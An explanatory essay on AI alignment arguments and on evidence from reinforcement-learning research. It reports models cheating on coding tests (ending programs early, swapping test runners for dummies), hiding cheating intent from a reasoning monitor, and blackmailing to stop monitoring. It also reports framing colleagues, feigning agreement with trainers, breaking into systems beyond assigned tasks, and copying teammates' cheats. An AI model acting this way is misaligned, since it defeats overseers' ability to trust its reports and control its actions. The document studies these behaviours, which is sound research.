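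Pope thought comparisons with evolution were almost useless for predicting how AI training will go. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but they came to want other things, such as ice cream. Evolution worked on the genome, which sets up how the brain learns, and had little direct influence on what each person learned to want. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could hardly have come to value it. Training works directly on a network's learned behaviour, and the network can already have a concept of human values.

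Pope argues that people like ice cream because eating it triggers reward circuits in the brain, and that trainers should therefore avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admitted that this wouldn't be easy, and the undetected lies that worry Byrnes are one reason. Similar learning methods and data also don't guarantee similar aims. Psychopaths, for example, have human brains and grow up among other people. Pope's argument makes a wholly alien mind less likely, but it doesn't rule out a fairly human mind that is dangerous.

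### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people would by default lose control of a superhuman AI. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why chatbots that mostly seem to be trying to help shouldn't give people hope. Soares answered with the comparison to evolution, which the book also uses. He added that if an AI doesn't care about people at all and uses the world's resources for its own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

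Yudkowsky and Soares don't mean the book's title as a claim of complete certainty. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. They still consider it overwhelmingly more likely that AI would kill everyone than keep people alive. A reviewer in Lawfare judged the central thesis unproven, partly because the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is. If the case against trusting helpful chatbots rests mainly on evolution, Pope's objections weaken it considerably, but they don't undermine the distinction between knowing and caring.

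### Where Byrnes disagrees with Yudkowsky

Byrnes also expects powerful AI to be badly misaligned unless somebody has new ideas, but in *Foom & Doom 2* he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about finding them. He too thinks the comparison with evolution is misleading, though he has future RL agents in mind. Evolution shaped human desires in two steps. It produced innate drives such as hunger, which then shaped each person's desires over a lifetime. Byrnes expects programmers to write an AI's innate drives directly, as its reward function, which would leave only the second step. He thinks this is probably an improvement, but nobody yet knows what reward function to write.

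Byrnes also thinks a superintelligence need not care only about outcomes. A preference is purely outcome-based if it concerns only the state of the world after an action, usually long after. Such preferences make an agent effective, but they also give it reasons to seek power. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to have some of these preferences, along with others such as wanting to be a good friend. He reads Yudkowsky as expecting a superintelligence to behave as if it had only outcome-based preferences, though he added a note that a commenter had called this a misreading.

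One argument for that expectation is that AIs with purely outcome-based preferences would outcompete the rest. Byrnes replies that the mathematician John von Neumann had ordinary human motives, yet an AI equal to a million sped-up copies of him could probably stop any rival from ever appearing. Another argument is that training selects for whatever earns the most reward, and single-minded pursuit of reward would earn the most. Byrnes takes this argument seriously for RL agents whose reward depends only on visible behaviour, so he is looking for a different kind of reward.

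The same commenter argued that preferences about an agent's own conduct are fragile. An AI that objects to committing murder itself might build a successor without that objection, whereas an AI that wants more people to be alive would build a successor that wants the same. Byrnes answered with the example of an AI that wants a certain person to hold power. If it cares only about the distant future, it might lock the person up somewhere safe, gather power for itself and hand it over later. If it wants the person to hold power continuously, it can't do this, and it would want its successors to keep the person in power too. This is a good answer for preferences about what the world should be like in the meantime, but Byrnes was less sure about preferences about an agent's own character.

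If a superintelligence can have such preferences, designers have a wider target. The AI could hand power to a person or an institution, or arrange a long period of reflection and accept the result, without knowing exactly what the best future is. Byrnes concedes that this could end in a permanent dictatorship, though perhaps not in extinction. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a critique of the 2025 book, Joe Carlsmith similarly argues that an AI mainly needs to reject opportunities to go rogue, and that its reasons needn't be especially human.

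Yudkowsky doesn't demand perfection either. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he explains that by "lethally difficult" he means current alignment techniques are unlikely to produce even an AI that leaves anyone alive. His disagreement with Byrnes about how precisely an AI must be aligned therefore matters mainly if developers can avoid building one that schemes against them, and neither man thinks anyone yet knows how to do that for a superintelligence.

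## What happened when reinforcement learning on language models was scaled up

From late 2024, AI companies trained their language models much more heavily with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. This partly tested the idea that reward-trained agents are harder to align than language models. The test was only partial because the models still learned from human text first, but success at tasks now shaped much more of their behaviour. If their good conduct came from the text and reward for success weakened it, they should have started to lie and cheat more.

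### Byrnes's prediction

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argued that RLHF leaves the ratio of reliable to treacherous kindness roughly where pretraining set it. But RLVR selects for success by any means, so he expected it to increase treacherous behaviour at the expense of everything else.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose 97 per cent of a model's behaviour is reliably kind and 3 per cent is treacherous, and the treacherous behaviour includes cheating on tasks whenever possible. Cheating succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and honest work 40 per cent. If each round of training multiplies a behaviour's share by its success rate, the ratio of treacherous to kind behaviour grows by a factor of 1.5 every round. Treachery makes up 19 per cent of behaviour after five rounds and 64 per cent after ten. If engineers repair the tasks so that both kinds of behaviour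 succeed equally often, the treacherous share stays at 3 per cent.

Byrnes describes this as an exchange rate, with developers accepting more treachery in return for more competence. He thought they could get a better rate, because early RLVR tasks had bugs that let models succeed by cheating. He didn't know whether they could ever eliminate the treachery, since a model might behave well in training only because it had worked out what training rewards. He also based the forecast partly on complaints from heavy users that the newest reasoning models lied and cheated more than older ones, so those complaints can't confirm it. The behaviour of later models is a better test.

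### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) credit its reasoning to "pure reinforcement learning", meaning that they skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples. The model started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, so it was not a pure RL agent like AlphaGo Zero.

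At each step of the RL, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program gave a reward for a correct answer and another for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The algorithm then compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Leaving the format reward aside, if four of the 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore depends on a base model that sometimes succeeds. Guo and colleagues make the same point, noting that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a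 great deal of mathematics and code, which allowed it to produce plausible solutions for RL to pick out.

During 10,400 steps of training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it began to write "wait" much more often as it rechecked its work. It also mixed English and Chinese within a single response, which made the reasoning hard to read. Guo and colleagues think this may be because the base model was trained mostly on text in those two languages. A correct answer received the same reward whether or not its reasoning mixed them.

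For the later model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. The model could have picked up the habit of readable reasoning from human writing, but training preserved it only once the researchers rewarded it. A very small KL penalty discouraged the model from diverging from a reference model throughout training, but the researchers replaced that reference with the latest version every 400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow the model's movement away from human text without limiting how far it went.

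R1-Zero was trained from the base model with RL alone, so these changes are effects of RL. But mixing languages is only a nuisance and doesn't show that a model has become less honest. DeepSeek's team did worry about cheating, and didn't use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found that these tend to lead to reward hacking in long runs. When they trained DeepSeek-R1 to suit human preferences, they used learned reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

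### Cheating on coding tasks

A program that checks code can reward only what its tests measure. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a very hard problem, and 15 honest attempts fail while one passes by cheating. By DeepSeek's formula, the cheat has an advantage of 3.87, more than twice that of an honest solution to an easier problem that four of 16 attempts solve. A model may therefore learn to cheat especially fast from problems that are too hard or have a faulty test.

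The CoastRunners agent could only find its lagoon by chance, but a language model can read the test file and reason about how to get around the tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that because models can reason about how they are evaluated, reward hacking is more than a collection of isolated bugs.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI of models whose written reasoning revealed that they meant to cheat. A second model, used as a monitor, could detect cheating on coding tasks by reading this reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, models under strong optimisation went on cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. Byrnes's argument about undetected lies would predict this. The change followed from what the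 reward penalised, so it is good evidence about RL. Vaid also reports that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn to conceal cheating even when training penalises only their final actions, and that the habit carries over to tasks they haven't seen.

Models can also learn to cheat before RL begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) built a task in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks its answer. They verified the arithmetic separately, so they always knew which the model had done. When as little as 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples showed tampering, models learned to tamper. The behaviour resurfaced during later RL, which made it more common and spread it to other kinds of task. Many developers train models on the outputs of other models, so a few undetected cheats in those outputs could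 matter a good deal.

### From cheating to other misconduct

Cheating on a faulty test is not very dangerous in itself, but in November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tests also misbehaved in situations that had nothing to do with them. They taught the model about three ways to cheat, through either its prompt or invented documents, and then trained it with RL on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks, where those cheats worked. One cheat was to end the program before the tests could run, with a signal that everything had gone well. After learning to cheat, the model also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to accept its trainers' aims.

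In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov list three remedies that worked in Anthropic's study. Developers could stop the model from cheating, add varied safety training based on human feedback, or use inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Inoculation prompting is the most revealing because it leaves the reward and the cheating in place and changes only what the cheating means, so that the model is no longer practising disobedience when it cheats. This supports the idea that the wider misconduct comes partly from the associations that cheating has in human text, and that learning from text can therefore also spread a fault that RL introduces.

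Yudelson and Ivanov also report that Anthropic had great difficulty getting Claude to discover the cheats without telling it about them. The study therefore shows what can happen after a model learns to cheat, but it is weaker evidence of how often ordinary training would lead a model to cheat.

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They compared each model with one that had gone through identical RL with the cheats disabled, which separates the effect of learning to cheat from that of RL in general. The table gives their results for two sizes of the open model Olmo after training on invented documents and then RL. The average covers six tests. In one, the model can use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that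 would monitor it. In another, it works at a trading firm and can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules.

| Model and run | Average over six tests (%) | Disrupting the monitor (%) | Framing a colleague (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8 | 4 | 65 |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0 | 10 | 39 |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3 | 9 | 25 |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

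The increase over the comparison model was clear for the larger Olmo but less certain for the smaller one, because its comparison model had also drifted slightly towards misconduct. Most of the effect came from the test about framing a colleague. Golechha and colleagues also found that a KL penalty could make matters worse in one respect, because models trained with it still learned to cheat but more often wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt.

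Jose and Stastny got a stronger result with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They used 103 coding problems with wrong tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. After only 24 training steps, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time, and they had also become more misaligned on a mixture of other tests. Models that never learned to cheat did not become more misaligned. With inoculation prompting, the models still cheated but scored about as well on the other tests as models that never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such prompts, so whether they work may depend on the model or the wording.

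Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misconduct beyond cheating. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a varied set of coding tasks and let them discover the cheats themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. The researchers had thought one set of tests was secure, but GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran them with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on tasks unlike those in training, including a chess game against a strong computer opponent. But they scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests, apart from one failure that Kimi had shown before training. Even ordering the models not to cheat while rewarding them for cheating did not produce a broader change.

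Both models do become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on examples of bad behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov think their RL taught the models a collection of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, but no general disposition. They suggest several possible reasons, including the variety of their tasks and the absence of documents presenting reward hacking as a single trait. They also admit their training may have been too weak.

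These experiments support part of Byrnes's prediction. RL that rewards cheating readily teaches models to cheat, and sometimes other misconduct follows. But in the runs where cheating was not rewarded, selection for success did little harm, which suggests that the harm he described depends heavily on faults in the tasks. The experiments were far smaller than the training of a leading model, and they can't show whether developers could keep tasks free enough of these faults over months of RL on difficult work.

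### Leike's assessment

Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in 2022 that language models made alignment easier. His *Alignment is not solved*, which looks back on 2025, recalls that it wasn't obvious whether this would remain true with much more RL. Early signs were bad. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on test cases, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 were often deceptive. Most of these early models would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived more than any previous model, although Anthropic corrected most of this before release. Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it, which he says "didn't age well".

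His main evidence for the improvement is automated auditing. One AI receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant for illegal goods, and tries to get the tested model to misbehave. Another AI reads the exchange and scores it. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time, and GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5.

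Leike was most impressed by how simple the remedies were. To stop models from committing blackmail and similar misconduct in agentic tests, Anthropic added some training examples, some RL tasks and some synthetic data for its reward models. The rate of such misconduct fell to essentially zero in Sonnet 4.5 and later models.

The later models' improvement counts against the strong prediction that more RL inevitably produces more treachery. It does not isolate the effect of RL, because Anthropic changed the safety training, the data and the models themselves at the same time. RL could have been pushing towards misconduct throughout while other training pushed harder against it. Developers may have made the tradeoff Byrnes described much more favourable without eliminating it.

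Leike acknowledges that the audits are also an imperfect measure. Anthropic used them to guide its training, so the scores may have improved more than behaviour did elsewhere. A model that recognises a test might also behave better during it than in use. Leike's team tried to estimate this effect by examining models' internal workings. They traced much of Opus 4.5's awareness of being tested to one set of training data and removed it. The finished model recognised tests less often and also behaved better, so Leike concludes that such awareness explains only a small part of the progress. He says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

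Leike's larger caveat is that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read what models write, invent good examples for them and judge whether a mitigation has worked. Once models act in ways that people don't understand, he expects alignment work to become more like improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on training models for difficult tasks without clear answers and made little progress. He also notes that Anthropic could easily make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable. This is a practical example of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's goals can vary independently of its capability, and it means that methods as simple as those used to align a model could also misalign it.

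Leike's plan is to align a model that does alignment research as well as people do, then let it work on the harder problem. A reader objected beneath the post that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, while thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. The reader added that people's own explanations currently help guide a model's judgement, but will help less as models go beyond what people can do. Leike would presumably reply to part of this that people can still check research at a human level, but the objection is strongest for small errors of judgement spread through a whole project, which no single check would find.

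Other researchers are similarly divided. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. In the same article, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says that basic methods for supervising stronger models have worked better than he expected, but that much will break down once models far exceed human ability. The forum essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* takes a middle position. Its writer is less worried than he or she was five years ago, mainly because of the properties of language models, but guesses that only 10 to 20 per cent of the work is done and doubts that the rest will be finished in time.

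### The models of 2026

The improvement that Leike described did not continue smoothly. By August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI's agents had broken into some of its internal systems during testing and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UK AI Security Institute had also recorded 19 unauthorised actions during its tests of models' hacking skills, including attempts to create false online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for most of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The count doesn't show how often models act this way, and tests that ask a model to hack are more likely than most to lead to such actions. Still, the models acted on their own initiative, in ways that a chatbot without tools could hardly have done.

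OpenAI treated its largest RL runs as a particular source of risk. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. It waited longer to resume certain larger RL runs for future versions of its Astra model, until it had set stricter safety and security requirements for their training environments. It restarted the large run on August 28. OpenAI also monitored GPT-6 Astra's full record of work, including its reasoning, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it.

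In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to be much better at working without human help. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that in internal tests the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

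The cancellation can support either side. A leading developer with two years' experience of RLVR still produced a model it considered too deceptive to release, as Byrnes would expect. But testing revealed the problem while people could still understand it, as Leike's approach requires. The reports cover only one finished model and don't compare it with the same model after less RL, so they can't establish that RL caused the deception.

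Misconduct can also appear without any further training. In Vaid's study, programming agents received problems with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. They were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and report a problem they couldn't solve. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

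Rejecting the cheats had a limited effect. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem in the same conversation (70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for those that hadn't). The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. A clear warning from an honest teammate greatly reduced cheating if it arrived before the system had accepted a cheat, but most agents cheated anyway if it arrived afterwards.

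Vaid used finished models whose settings didn't change, so the experiments isolate the effect of what agents saw, not of RL. RL may have taught the models to aim for what a grader accepts. In one comparison, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. But people also break rules more readily when they see others get away with it, and a model could have learned this from human writing. Vaid emphasises this second explanation, in which the misconduct is a kind of imitation.

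In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test and did not copy the cheat. A model that has been through modern training can therefore keep to a rule under this pressure, though the comparison doesn't show which part of Anthropic's training made the difference. The ranking of companies may not be stable. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from its teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.
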